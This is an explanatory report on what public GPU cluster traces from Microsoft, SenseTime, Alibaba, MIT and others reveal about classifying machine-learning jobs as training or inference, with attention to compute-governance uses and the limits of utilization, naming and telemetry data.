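# What public GPU cluster traces show about classifying machine-learning jobs

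## What a GPU cluster trace records and what a workload classifier must decide

A GPU cluster is a group of shared servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that run thousands of simple calculations at once. Companies and universities use these clusters to build and run machine-learning models, and for scientific computing in fields such as chemistry and physics. Software on the cluster logs every job, often with measurements of the hardware. Operators including Microsoft, Alibaba and MIT have released such logs to the public, and these released logs are called cluster traces.

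Most studies of these traces look for ways to get more work out of expensive chips. The same data has since become relevant to AI regulation. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that compute providers, the firms that rent out or operate the hardware, could help governments enforce rules on the most powerful AI systems. Providers already collect technical data on how customers use their machines, and Heim and colleagues thought this data could probably distinguish the training of a large model from other work. A workload classifier is a procedure that assigns a job to a category based on its records. Outsiders rarely see a provider's own data, so the public traces are the best place to test how well jobs can be classified from their records.

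### From submission to end

A user submits a job by giving the cluster a program and a request for GPUs, processor cores, memory and, on many clusters, a maximum running time. A control program called the scheduler puts the job in a queue. When enough GPUs are free, the scheduler picks machines for the job (its placement) and starts it. The job runs until the program finishes or crashes, the user cancels it, or it reaches its time limit.

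The documentation of Alibaba's *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020* (2021), a trace from the company's machine-learning platform, distinguishes three levels. A user submits a job, the job is split into tasks by role, and each task runs as one or more instances. In Alibaba's example, one task has a single parameter server, which keeps the shared copy of the model and needs six processor cores and no GPU. The other task has two workers, each needing four cores and half a GPU. The whole job therefore needs 14 cores and one GPU. Counting each instance as a job would give three jobs instead of one.

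*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) follows 7,399 jobs over ten days in the fall of 2024 on a Princeton University cluster with 319 GPUs. The median single-GPU request queued for nearly two hours, and the median multi-GPU request queued for two days. About 61% of jobs completed, 34% hit their time limit, and the rest failed or were cancelled by users. Only about a fifth of the requested durations came within a factor of two of the real running time, so a classifier should use the recorded start and end times and put little weight on the requested duration. Some jobs hit the limit on purpose because the program saves its progress and can resume later, so one long training run can appear in the log as several unrelated jobs.

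### Three layers of data

Here is an invented row for one job, with five columns.

| Job (disguised ID) | GPUs requested | Running time | Average GPU utilization | Declared type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1e | 16 | 9 hours | 97% | training |

The first three columns are scheduler records, which the cluster manager already keeps on each job. The fourth is telemetry, meaning hardware readings that monitoring software samples while the job runs. Other common readings are memory in use, power and network traffic. The fifth is a declared label, which the user supplies and nobody measures. Only the label identifies the row as an ordinary training run, because sixteen GPUs that stay busy for nine hours could also be used to answer customers' questions or simulate a protein.

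Few traces combine scheduler records, GPU readings and job-type labels. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) released one that comes close in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*. It includes scheduler fields, GPU readings taken every tenth of a second, and a subset of about 6,000 jobs whose type is known because they ran standard public code. The monitoring tool had no information from the scheduler, and the two GPUs in one server could belong to different users, so the team had to match readings to jobs afterwards. Alibaba's 2020 trace gives only telemetry averages and maxima over the life of each instance, which is a serious loss for classification because an average removes any rhythm in the readings. Alibaba's staff instead labelled jobs by examining their inputs, such as the scripts they launched, and the labels cover only around 9% of instances.

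Operators publish traces mainly because they want help. Samsi and colleagues hoped that outsiders would find better scheduling policies, predict failures and reduce power consumption. They also asked whether anyone could tell AI jobs from other computing in anonymized data, partly to catch users who mine cryptocurrency. Before release, they deleted job names and working directories and replaced each job, user and machine identifier with a consistent scrambled code, so readers can still link a job's records across files. Alibaba also disguised names and shifted all dates by a constant, preserving the hour and the day of the week. Removing or disguising names makes classification harder because a job or folder name often reveals what the job is.

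### What training and inference do on the chip

A neural network consists mostly of weights, which are large tables of numbers. In a forward pass, the GPU multiplies the input by the first layer's weights, passes the result to the next layer, and continues until it reaches the output. Inference, which means running a trained model, uses only forward passes and does not change the weights.

Training adds two stages. The program compares the output with the desired one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss; these quantities are the gradients. Finally an optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights, and the next batch of data begins. For a layer that computes Y = XW from input X and weights W, the backward pass starts from G, the gradient of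 the loss with respect to Y, and needs two products:

- GWᵀ, the gradient for the layer before it
- XᵀG, the gradient for the layer's own weights

That makes one matrix multiplication forward and two backward.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded GPU power draw ten times a second in 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of serving, in which a language model answers requests. In fine-tuning, the forward pass produced a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass produced a longer, more uneven one. Power dropped to a plateau whenever the program stopped to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. Serving alternated between two phases, prefill and decode. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once at high power. Decode produces the answer one word fragment at a time and draws less power because the chip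 spends much of that phase reading memory.

These patterns can overlap. When a server keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests start and finish at similar times, and power rises and falls as one group finishes and the next starts. Regular rises and falls in power are therefore weak evidence of training by themselves. The weight update looks more promising because inference has no such step, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that training seemed especially recognizable by the update in the power draw of a single chip. Large training jobs are also easier to recognize because their GPUs move through the stages together, so their power peaks coincide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarizes a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3% headroom below the hardware's maximum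 power rating, compared with about 21% for inference.

Training also needs more memory than serving the same model. In *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026), Kim, Jeon and colleagues at Samsung SDS put the requirement at about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer's records. Their model had 32.76 billion weights, so training it needed about 525 GB. Serving it would take about 66 GB for the weights at two bytes each, plus a cache that grows with the conversation. A job's total memory is therefore a good clue to whether it is training or serving, but the memory used on one GPU is not. Kim and colleagues spread their job over 16 GPUs that each held 82 GB, including working data, and a single GPU serving the same model could easily hold that much. The total is a weaker clue for fine-tuning methods that train only a small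 add-on to a frozen model, because they avoid most of the gradients and optimizer records.

Network traffic can also help distinguish training from serving. GPUs that train one model on different slices of data must combine their gradients before each update. Sheinberg and colleagues found recurring bursts of traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in one server, in the multi-GPU jobs they examined. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to exchange little data with the outside internet, whereas a live service has to receive requests. Neither clue is conclusive. Serving a model too big for one GPU also produces traffic between GPUs, and 95% of the Princeton jobs requested a single GPU, so they would not exchange gradients between GPUs.

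The most direct evidence would be a record of whether the program overwrites the weights in memory. Heim and colleagues listed this among a job's observable properties, but judged in 2024 that nobody could yet collect it.

### What "100% utilization" means

GPU utilization is the reading that turns up most often in the traces, and its name misleads. The reference page for NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time, over the last sample period, in which "one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". A kernel is a program that runs on the chip, and the sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. As a formula:

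GPU utilization = time with at least one kernel running / length of the sample period

The standard utilization reading does not depend on how much of the GPU a kernel uses. An NVIDIA A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the arithmetic. Suppose job A keeps one SM busy for a full second, while job B keeps all 108 busy for half a second and then pauses. The reading is 100% for job A and 50% for job B, although job B used 54 times as much SM time. Sheinberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with an endless loop on a varying number of SMs, and found that the standard reading can greatly overstate the part of the chip in use. They preferred SM activity, another NVIDIA measurement, which accounts for how many SMs are at work. By that measure, half of the single-GPU jobs at Princeton averaged below 5%.

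A GPU can even show 100% utilization while doing no useful work. During one training run at Samsung SDS, the GPUs fell out of sync and hung for three hours, yet fifteen of the sixteen still showed 100%. Each GPU drew only about 190 watts during the hang, compared with 940 to 1,040 watts in normal computation. Kim and colleagues concluded that operators should monitor power and distrust utilization, which seems right for a classifier that must estimate how much computing took place.

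Samsi and colleagues use "SM utilization" for the standard time-based reading, while Sheinberg and colleagues use it for SM activity, so their percentages are not directly comparable. NVIDIA's "memory utilization" is the share of time the chip spent reading or writing memory, not the amount of memory a job occupies, which is a separate reading.

### The questions, and how to score the answers

A classifier may have to answer several questions about a job. The easiest is whether the job is AI at all. AI programs tend to use less precise number formats than scientific computing does, and counters on the chip can show this, but neither the MIT trace nor Alibaba's 2020 trace includes such counters. The next question is whether the job is training or inference, and the evidence for that is the marks described above. Heim and colleagues expected GPU utilization to stay constant in training and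 to vary in inference. That seems right for online inference, where the number of live requests varies. Offline inference, which runs a finished model over a stored batch of data, can keep a GPU as steadily busy as training does.

It is even harder to tell what kind of model a job trains or runs, because different models perform much the same matrix multiplications, and harder still to tell how large the model is. Regulators most often want to know whether training a model used more computation than a legal threshold above which extra duties apply. Such thresholds count FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A provider can easily calculate an upper limit for a job from the number of GPUs, the hours and the chip's top speed, which are all on record, and can then discard most jobs as too small to matter. Heim and colleagues point out that this requires no classification.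 Showing that a particular model exceeded the threshold requires knowing which jobs were training, estimating the chip's speed in use realistically, and finding all the jobs that contributed to the model.

Whatever the question, four counts describe the result. Take "training" as the class of interest. True positives (TP) are training jobs that the classifier flags, false positives (FP) are other jobs that it flags, false negatives (FN) are training jobs that it misses, and true negatives (TN) are other jobs that it leaves alone. Then:

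- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all jobs that belong to the class. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

If a classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate is given 10,000 jobs, half of them training, it flags 4,750 training jobs and 250 others, so its precision is 95%. If only 100 of the 10,000 are training, it flags 95 of them and 495 other jobs, and its precision falls to 16%. This is why Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in real use, where a false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

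The base rate of a class also depends on whether one counts jobs or GPU hours. At Princeton, the small fraction of jobs that used several GPUs took a disproportionate share of the GPU time. About 18% of jobs on the same cluster left their GPUs idle from start to finish and so had no GPU activity to classify, but they took up less than 3% of the reserved time.

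## Microsoft Philly and SenseTime Helios: records of training clusters

Philly was Microsoft's internal service for training machine-learning models. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 jobs that hundreds of users ran on it over 75 days, from October to December 2017. The cluster had thousands of identical GPUs, in servers that held two or eight each. Product groups used it for tasks such as image classification and speech recognition. They trained convolutional and recurrent networks, which are older designs than the transformers behind today's language models.

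Philly was a training cluster, so its records show how training appears in monitoring data when nobody is trying to hide it. However, its jobs are labeled "training" because of the cluster's purpose. Nobody checked that each job was changing weights, and some crashed before they could have trained anything.

### What Microsoft recorded and what it released

Jeon and colleagues combined the scheduler's log, the text that each program printed as it ran, and hardware readings taken every minute. Microsoft Research's public *philly-traces* repository contains only part of this data, in five files. One lists the jobs, with each job's status, submission time, anonymized codes for the user and the user's group, and the start, end, machines and GPUs of each attempt to run it. Three more files give GPU utilization, CPU utilization and free memory for every server, every minute. The last lists how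 many GPUs each machine has and how much memory they have.

The Philly files contain no job name, command, model or job type. The monitoring system reported each GPU's power draw and memory utilization, but the release omits both, so nobody can use the trace to test whether power draw identifies training jobs.

The printed text would have been the most direct evidence, since many training programs print the loss as they run. But Jeon and colleagues could follow the loss from epoch to epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data) for only around 2,502 jobs, under 3% of the total, because not every program printed it. An investigator therefore learns very little from finding no loss curve in a job's output.

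The sample record in the repository shows another problem. An eight-GPU job ran for 74 seconds on one server. Seven seconds after it stopped, the scheduler restarted it on a different server, where it ran for more than two days. Both attempts have the same job ID. A classifier that treated each attempt as a separate job would receive one run too short to show any pattern and one long run, with nothing to link them.

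The released file also differs from the dataset in the paper. It contains more jobs over a longer period (117,325 jobs submitted between August 7 and December 22, 2017), although Microsoft describes it as a subset of the paper's workload. Some jobs have no recorded attempt, some attempts lack a start or end time, and jobs still running when Microsoft took the snapshot have no end time. Anyone who tests a classifier on the file should recompute the paper's percentages before relying on them.

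### Half-idle GPUs in ordinary training

Average GPU utilization across all jobs was 52.3%. Jeon and colleagues broke the figure down by number of GPUs and by how the job ended. A "passed" job finished, a "killed" job was stopped by the user, and an "unsuccessful" job kept failing after a fixed number of retries.

| GPUs in the job | Passed | Killed | Unsuccessful | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 37.0% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
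| 4 | 51.1% | 34.4% | 51.0% | 45.2% |
| 8 | 51.1% | 60.6% | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| 16 | 44.9% | 37.0% | 39.0% | 40.4% |
| All sizes | 52.4% | 43.0% | 60.4% | 52.3% |

GPU utilization is highest for jobs that use eight GPUs, the most that fit in one server, and lowest for jobs that use 16. Jobs that failed had higher average utilization than jobs that passed.

These figures also overstate how much of each chip was in use. They come from the standard time-based reading, so the team called them an upper bound. The GPUs sat idle while programs read data from storage or waited for gradients from other GPUs, and some programs used the hardware inefficiently.

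Low GPU utilization is therefore no evidence that a job isn't training. A rule that looked for GPUs running close to 100% would have missed much of the work on a cluster used almost entirely for training. Microsoft had retired Philly by 2022, and according to a paper on a later trace, training jobs had changed dramatically since 2017, so a rule should not treat 52% as the normal level for training.

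### Why the same training job gives different readings

Part of the variation comes from where the scheduler puts the job. Philly's scheduler first tried to give each job GPUs that were close together, because GPUs in one server exchange data faster than GPUs in different servers. If it could not find such GPUs after several tries, it accepted more scattered ones.

To measure the effect, Jeon and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on two GPUs in several arrangements, with 32 images per batch:

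| Arrangement | GPU utilization | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Both GPUs in one server | 57.7% | 114.8 |
| One GPU in each of two servers | 49.6% | 98.0 |
| Two servers, each also running another job | 37.5% | 75.6 |
| Two servers, with other jobs also using the network between them | 36.5% | 74.1 |

Doubling the batch size in the first arrangement raised utilization to 71.1%. Utilization when training the same network on two GPUs of the same kind could therefore be anywhere from about 37% to 71%, and the user controlled only the batch size.

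The cluster's own records support this. Eight-GPU jobs that filled a single server averaged 56.9% GPU utilization. For 16-GPU jobs, the average was 43.7% on two servers, 40.9% on four and 28.6% on eight. (The paper's text gives 34.3% for 16-GPU jobs on two servers, but its table gives 43.7%, which looks like two swapped digits.) More than 90% of the jobs spread over eight servers stayed below 66%, so a classifier that required 66% would have had a recall under 10% on them, even though they all came from a training cluster.

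The cluster records alone would be weak evidence for this, because models and batch sizes differed between jobs and the team could not tell how each job would have performed with better placement. Utilization also fell in the ResNet-50 experiment, which used the same model throughout.

A classifier could account for placement, because the Philly file records which machines each attempt used. A 16-GPU job could then be compared only with others spread across the same number of servers. Correcting for the effect of other jobs on the same machines is harder, because it requires the records of every job running there at the same time. A cluster operator has those records, but an outside auditor who receives only one customer's records does not.

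### Killed and failed jobs

About 31% of Philly's jobs did not finish normally, and these jobs used more than half of the GPU time (number of GPUs multiplied by hours run).

| Outcome | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 69.3% | 44.5% |
| Killed by the user | 13.5% | 37.7% |
| Unsuccessful | 17.2% | 17.8% |

Based on these shares, the average killed job used more than four times as much GPU time as the average job that passed. Killed jobs may be the most important entries in the log for someone trying to find out who trained a model, even though they look like waste to a cluster manager.

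Users who kill a training run have often already got what they wanted from it. Among the passed jobs whose loss the team could track, about 75% came within 0.1% of their best loss after 40% of their epochs, and the killed jobs showed a similar pattern. Users set more epochs than they needed. A user who sees the loss flatten can stop the job and keep the last checkpoint, and the scheduler will record the job as killed even though it produced a good model. A regulator who counted only completed jobs toward a compute threshold would have missed 55% of the GPU time on Philly.

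"Unsuccessful" is a mixed category as well. Jeon and colleagues recorded how long jobs ran before each kind of failure. Syntax errors typically stopped a job after about 35 seconds, and unreadable input files after under two minutes, so most of these jobs can hardly have trained anything. Problems with saving a checkpoint appeared after a median of about three hours. Failures in the communication between a job's processes appeared after a median of 23 hours, and a tenth of them after more than nine days. All these jobs have the same status, so running time is a better guide than status to whether any training took place.

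Repeated failures can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. The scheduler retried failed jobs automatically, and users resubmitted broken programs. The eight most common causes averaged 2.3 failures per job and 38.8 per user. The most frequent cause, a server running out of main memory, accounted for 12,076 failures from just 65 users, many of them from one engineer who kept submitting jobs with the same fault. Such a log contains thousands of near-copies. If some are in the training data and others are in the test data, the classifier will score well by recognizing that engineer's broken program, and the score won't show how well it would classify another user's jobs. Splitting the data by user, so that nobody's jobs appear in both sets, avoids this problem.

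Microsoft's team wrote more than 230 rules that searched the programs' output for telltale messages, and these left only 4.2% of failures unexplained. The released files don't allow a comparable analysis because they record that a job failed but not why.

### Helios and the prediction of job duration

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for computer vision, gave researchers a much larger set of records. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) analyses six months of records from 2020, covering 3.36 million jobs on four clusters, together called Helios, with 6,416 GPUs in total.

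About 1.78 million of these jobs, or 53%, used only CPUs. The scheduler record shows that they requested no GPUs, so an investigator can rule them out as large-model training on GPUs without looking at telemetry. This removes about half of the possible false alarms. The excluded jobs still matter to an investigator, because data for a training run is typically prepared on CPUs.

Hu and colleagues wanted to shorten the queue. If a scheduler runs short jobs first, the average user waits less, but the scheduler must then know how long a job will take before it starts. They predicted this from the submission record and the history of the cluster:

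1. The scheduler notes the user, the job name and the number of GPUs requested.
2. If the user has never submitted a job before, it takes the average duration of all past jobs that requested the same number of GPUs.
3. If the user is known but has never used a similar job name, it takes the average over that user's own past jobs with the same number of GPUs.
4. If the user has run jobs with similar names, it averages the durations of those jobs and gives the recent ones more weight.
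5. A second method makes its own estimate. It is a set of decision trees, which the team trained on past jobs using the user, the group, the job name, the number of GPUs and the time of submission.
6. The scheduler blends the two estimates and multiplies the result by the number of GPUs. Jobs with the smallest product run first.

With P₁ for the estimate from steps 2 to 4, P₂ for the decision trees' estimate, N for the number of GPUs and λ for a weight between 0 and 1, the final quantity is

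expected GPU time = N · (λ·P₁ + (1 − λ)·P₂)

The scheduler compares job names by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. "resnet_run1" and "resnet_run2" are one change apart, so the scheduler would treat them as versions of the same job. This doesn't require any information that ResNet is an image network or that either job is training.

Hu and colleagues did not report how far their predicted durations were off for individual jobs. They simulated the queue and found that their method shortened the average time from submission to completion by a factor of up to 6.5, about as well as a scheduler given every duration in advance. This is a lenient test of prediction because only the order of the jobs matters. If the method had predicted exactly twice the true duration for every job, the order would still have been perfect. The error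 of about 3.6% in the paper is for a separate forecast of how many machines would be in use.

Better evidence on individual jobs comes from other clusters. *The Case for Task Sampling based Learning for Cluster Job Scheduling* (2021) tested a leading predictor that also relies on job history, using one trace from the investment firm Two Sigma and two from Google. The median error was 37% on the Two Sigma trace and 21% and 72% on the Google traces. These were general computing clusters, so the numbers may not carry over to GPU jobs. Predictions can be more accurate for recurring tasks. On Alibaba's 2020 trace, Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2022) predicted the durations of most recurring tasks to within 25%.

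### What a job name can identify

The Helios predictor estimates how long a job will run from similar jobs the same user ran before, without determining what kind of work the job does. If a user's last ten jobs with a certain name took six hours each, the next one will probably take six hours too, whether it trains a network, evaluates one or renders video. A classifier of job types could use the same method only if someone had already labelled the earlier jobs.

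Predicting from past jobs also fails on new work. For an unknown user, the Helios method uses an average over all users' jobs of the same size. *Prediction-Assisted Online Distributed Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Clusters* (2025) describes a scheduler that turns the user's details, the dataset and the command into a code and looks for earlier jobs with the same code. If there are none, it predicts zero training steps and lets the job start quickly. This is sensible for scheduling but awkward for inspection, because a new customer's first large training run is the kind of job a regulator would want to notice.

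Users write the job names themselves. The *FRESCO Repository Description*, a guide to a collection of scheduler logs at Purdue University, defines the field as a "descriptive job name specified by the user", and no step in the Helios method checks that a name is true. This did little harm at SenseTime, where a user who mislabelled jobs would only have made the queue less efficient. But a customer who wanted to avoid a reporting rule could call a training run "eval_batch_3" without losing anything. Names are probably still useful for sorting the jobs of people with no reason to lie and for linking repeated runs of a single project, but they are poor evidence of what a job does when the user has a reason to hide it.

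Hu later moved away from job names. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025), with Hu as one of its two lead authors, argues that predictors of this type are usually inaccurate because they use little more than the job name and the user. It proposes SchedMate, which has a language model read the job's source code and extract the model's name, the dataset and the planned number of training steps. SchedMate then looks for past jobs with a similar description. This comes much closer to identifying the job than using its name does. The code is also harder to fake than the name because it has to do the job's actual work.

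According to the SchedMate paper, the operators of Philly and Helios could read the code and logs of every job, which is natural when the users are employees. A cloud provider may not have the same access if its customers regard their code as a trade secret.

### A research cluster for contrast

*Tear Up the Bubble Boom* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes CloudBrain-I, a cluster of about 1,100 GPUs at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in China. Unlike Philly and Helios, which belonged to companies, CloudBrain-I served mostly students and academic researchers. Over 328 days in 2020 and 2021, they ran about 155,000 GPU jobs, and the monitoring system recorded GPU utilization every 15 seconds.

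Average GPU utilization was 21%, well under half of Philly's. One reason was debugging, in which a researcher reserves a GPU and tries out code by hand. Of the GPU time that debugging jobs reserved, about 42% was idle and another 36% was on GPUs they never used. About 40% of these jobs ran up to or past the eight-hour limit, partly because people forgot to stop them. Of all jobs, 24% left at least one GPU unused throughout. Multiplying running time by the number of GPUs would therefore greatly overstate the computing done on this cluster.

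The user field was also less reliable, because several members of a research group sometimes shared one account. A method like the one from Helios, which relies on each user's history, would then average over people with different projects. Yang and colleagues used job names and the software packages that jobs loaded to infer which kinds of model people were running. That is reasonable for a general description of the cluster, but they had no independent record to check the inferences against.

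### No serving jobs to compare

Neither Philly nor Helios can be used to test whether a classifier tells training from serving. If every job in Philly is training, every flag is correct, so even a classifier that flags jobs at random has 100% precision. The false-positive rate cannot be calculated, because there are no other jobs to flag by mistake. Philly is useful only for measuring recall, and the utilization figures above suggest that many simple rules would miss a lot of training.

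Helios covered a wider mix of development work, including some inference, but its records do not label jobs by type, so they cannot be used to check a classifier's results on its 1.58 million GPU jobs.

CloudBrain-I also ran inference, but Yang and colleagues explain that those jobs would be a poor stand-in for live serving because researchers there mostly ran finished models offline, over a fixed set of test data. A trace can show how training and live serving differ in practice only if it includes both kinds of job and labels each one, as does the trace from a later Alibaba cluster that Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe.

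## Alibaba PAI, 2020: training and inference jobs in one cluster

Alibaba's Platform for Artificial Intelligence (PAI) is a service for building and running machine-learning models. In July and August 2020 the company logged the work on one PAI production cluster with 6,742 GPUs. Weng, Xiao and colleagues report in *MLaaS in the Wild* that more than 1,300 users submitted 1.2 million tasks with over 7.5 million instances. The users trained language models, image classifiers, recommendation models and reinforcement-learning systems on the cluster, and also ran finished models on it.

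PAI has the mix of training and inference jobs that Philly lacked, but the trace does not identify which job is which. PAI's scheduler starts containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and has no information about what the code inside does. Weng and colleagues therefore had no record of job type to release.

### Which columns could separate the two

Alibaba released seven tables, and none has a column for training or inference.

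| Table | Columns that might help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | user, status, start and end times | user and job names are scrambled |
| Tasks | role name, number of instances, CPU, memory and GPUs requested | most jobs have only one task |
| Instances | machine, start and end times | no hardware readings |
| Sensors | CPU, GPU, memory and network use | one average or maximum per instance |
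| Group tags | code for repeated jobs, workload tag | workload tag on around 9% of instances |
| Machine specifications | GPU model | hardware only |
| Machine readings | load on the whole machine | mixes all the instances on it |

A task's role name is the field in the trace that comes closest to separating training from inference. According to Weng and colleagues, a training job typically has parameter servers and workers, and an inference job has an evaluator. A task named "ps" is good evidence of training, because parameter servers collect updates to the weights. A job without a "ps" task may still be training, because many single-task jobs have a generic name such as "tensorflow". An earlier study of PAI's training tasks also recommended replacing parameter servers with direct exchange of gradients between GPUs, and jobs that did this would have no "ps" task. The name "evaluator" is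 ambiguous, since one job can launch workers and an evaluator together.

The workload tag is of limited use because its values describe different kinds of things, including "graphlearn" (a software framework), "bert" (a language model) and "ctr" (an application, predicting whether people will click on an advertisement). A job tagged "bert" could be training the model or using it. The 9% figure is also a little unclear, because the documentation counts instances but the identifier in that table stands for a whole job.

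The "ctr" tag, for click-through prediction, does not show whether an instance is training or inference. Click-through prediction accounted for over 6.7% of tasks, and Weng and colleagues found that about 25% of its instances were training and 75% were inference. A classifier that labeled every "ctr" instance as inference would be right about 75% of the time without distinguishing between the two. The paper reports only the overall split, so nobody can use it to check individual jobs.

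The sensor readings separate training from inference somewhat. In click-through prediction, inference instances used more CPU than training instances because they had to process a large volume of continuously arriving data. GPU use was low in both, with over 75% of instances using less than a tenth of a GPU. But some training jobs also use the CPU heavily. When PAI users trained graph neural networks, which learn from data such as links between shoppers and products, preparing the graph on CPUs took 30% to 90% of each training step. A rule based on CPU use would therefore need to know the application, which is missing for about 91% of instances.

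Weng and colleagues report that network input was orders of magnitude larger than output for most training and inference tasks, even though workers that exchange gradients must send data as well as receive it. Network readings therefore seem less useful for telling training from inference than they should be in principle. The trace has no power readings.

Alibaba later added a folder of batch times for distributed training jobs. If an analyst can match its entries to the main tables, the trace would have some confirmed training jobs but still no confirmed inference jobs.

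### Low GPU use and busy CPUs

The median instance requested half a GPU, and median use was 0.042 of a GPU. Weng and colleagues describe the second figure as use of the streaming multiprocessors, but their monitoring software queried the GPU driver, so it is probably the standard measure of how much of the time the GPU was running any work. If so, the share of the chip in use was lower still.

They attribute this to programs waiting for the CPU, not to a lack of work. They profiled three inference instances for click-through prediction and found that each spent around 80% of its running time on the CPU, fetching and preparing the next batch, and about 10% on GPU operations.

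Other jobs on the same machine could also make a job take longer. In one test, the team trained a click-through model in a container with eight virtual CPU cores and put artificial load on the machine's other cores. Training slowed by up to 28% because the programs still competed for cache, power and memory bandwidth. Among runs of recurring tasks, the slowest 15% also tended to be on machines with busier CPUs, while GPU utilization was about the same on machines with fast and slow runs.

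About 18% of instances barely used a GPU. Some of these were parameter servers, which are the clearest sign of training in the trace. A classifier that discards idle instances first would lose that evidence.

Language tasks were easier to pick out. They made up around 6.4% of tasks, and 40% of their instances requested more than one GPU and used over 0.4 of one, far above the median. High GPU use can therefore hint at the type of model, but it doesn't separate training from inference, because the language tasks included both.

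PAI's scheduler ran its own classifier. It estimated how efficiently each task would compute, using features such as the model and the records of similar past tasks, and reserved the best GPUs for tasks above a threshold. Weng and colleagues call these high-GPU tasks. The category was useful for assigning hardware, but it doesn't make the distinction a regulator would want, because it includes both training of advanced models and inference for important customer-facing applications. Machine type partly reflects this sorting, which matters to an analyst who uses it as a clue.

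### When several jobs share a GPU

PAI lets a user request a fraction of a GPU. For a request of 0.5, the scheduler guarantees half of the GPU's memory but no fixed share of its processors, which all instances on the chip use in turn. Weng and colleagues replayed the trace in a simulation without sharing and compared the results with the real cluster. Sharing halved the number of GPUs needed on average and cut it by up to 73% at the busiest hour, around 10 a.m.

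When jobs share a GPU, it is hard to attribute a reading to one of them. If a small training job has kernels running 40% of the time and an inference job on the same chip has them running 30% of the time, the chip's standard utilization reading will be between 40% and 70%, depending on how much the kernels overlap. That reading describes neither job, and a power reading would have the same problem. If the inference requests came in bursts, they could also hide the regular rhythm of the training steps.

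Alibaba's sensor table gives a GPU usage figure for each instance, but the documentation doesn't explain how the monitoring software divided a shared chip's activity. An analyst can still identify which instances overlapped, because the sensor table names the machine and GPU device and the instance table gives start and end times. Removing the instances that shared a GPU would leave cleaner readings but bias the sample, since small jobs are the ones that share.

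GPU sharing is less of a problem for heavy computation. GPUs were at 95% utilization or more in 7% of measurements, and on average only 4.5% of those busy GPUs were running more than one instance. A large training run would probably have its chips to itself, so sharing mostly affects jobs that an investigator could exclude by size. The exception is a large run split into many small pieces.

### A few heavy users and many repeated jobs

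The top 5% of users, roughly 65 accounts, submitted about 77% of all instances. Each ran more than 17,500 instances, while users in the bottom half ran fewer than 180 each. These figures count instances, not GPU hours, so they are only a rough guide to who used the hardware. A classifier trained on a random sample of instances would mostly learn patterns in these accounts' jobs.

Tasks that need gang scheduling, meaning that all their instances must start together, accounted for 79% of the GPUs requested. Distributed training usually needs gang scheduling, but so did around 85% of all instances in the cluster, so the requirement is a weak clue that a task is distributed training. It is also a poor guide to a task's size. The largest reinforcement-learning task ran over 1,000 instances, but each requested 0.05 of a GPU, for a total of little more than 50 GPUs. Counting each instance as one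 GPU would overstate the hardware by a factor of 20. Most instances in such tasks ran simulations on CPUs.

The most distinctive feature of the trace is repetition, with about 65% of tasks running at least five times. PAI generates a new job name for each submission, so Weng and colleagues could not find repeats by name as the Helios team did. Instead, they hashed the parts of a submission that stay the same (the script that starts the program, its command-line parameters, and where the data comes from and goes) into a short code called the group tag. Two jobs with the same tag are near-copies, but an outsider cannot read the script's name from the tag.

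A repeated job can be training or inference. Some PAI users retrained a model periodically, and others collected incoming requests and ran a trained model over them in a batch. The team gives three examples of recurring BERT inference jobs, all of which ran on a regular schedule with a stable running time. A nightly retraining job could look the same in the log.

An analyst testing a classifier should split the data by group tag as well as by user, so that near-copies of a job don't end up in both the training and test sets. Splitting by user alone, as for the repeated failures at Philly, may not prevent this, because different users can submit the same recurring task.

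### Predicting whether a job will fail

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?*, also used the PAI trace. They used a job's configuration and its performance in the first five minutes to predict whether it would fail. They took eight weeks of data and dropped unfinished jobs and jobs that ended within five minutes, which left 701,000 of the trace's 1.26 million jobs. The failure rate was 34.5%. In Alibaba's status column, "Terminated" means that a job succeeded.

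The team trained four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a neural network, on four weeks of jobs and tested them on the following week, then moved the window forward and repeated. They mainly wanted to know whether an operator could do better by reusing old classifiers than by always using the newest. On the PAI data, even picking the best old classifier with hindsight made no significant difference, which they attributed to the short period the data covered.

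Lyu and colleagues scored the classifiers by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen failed job a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They plotted the weekly AUCs for Alibaba but did not give the numbers.

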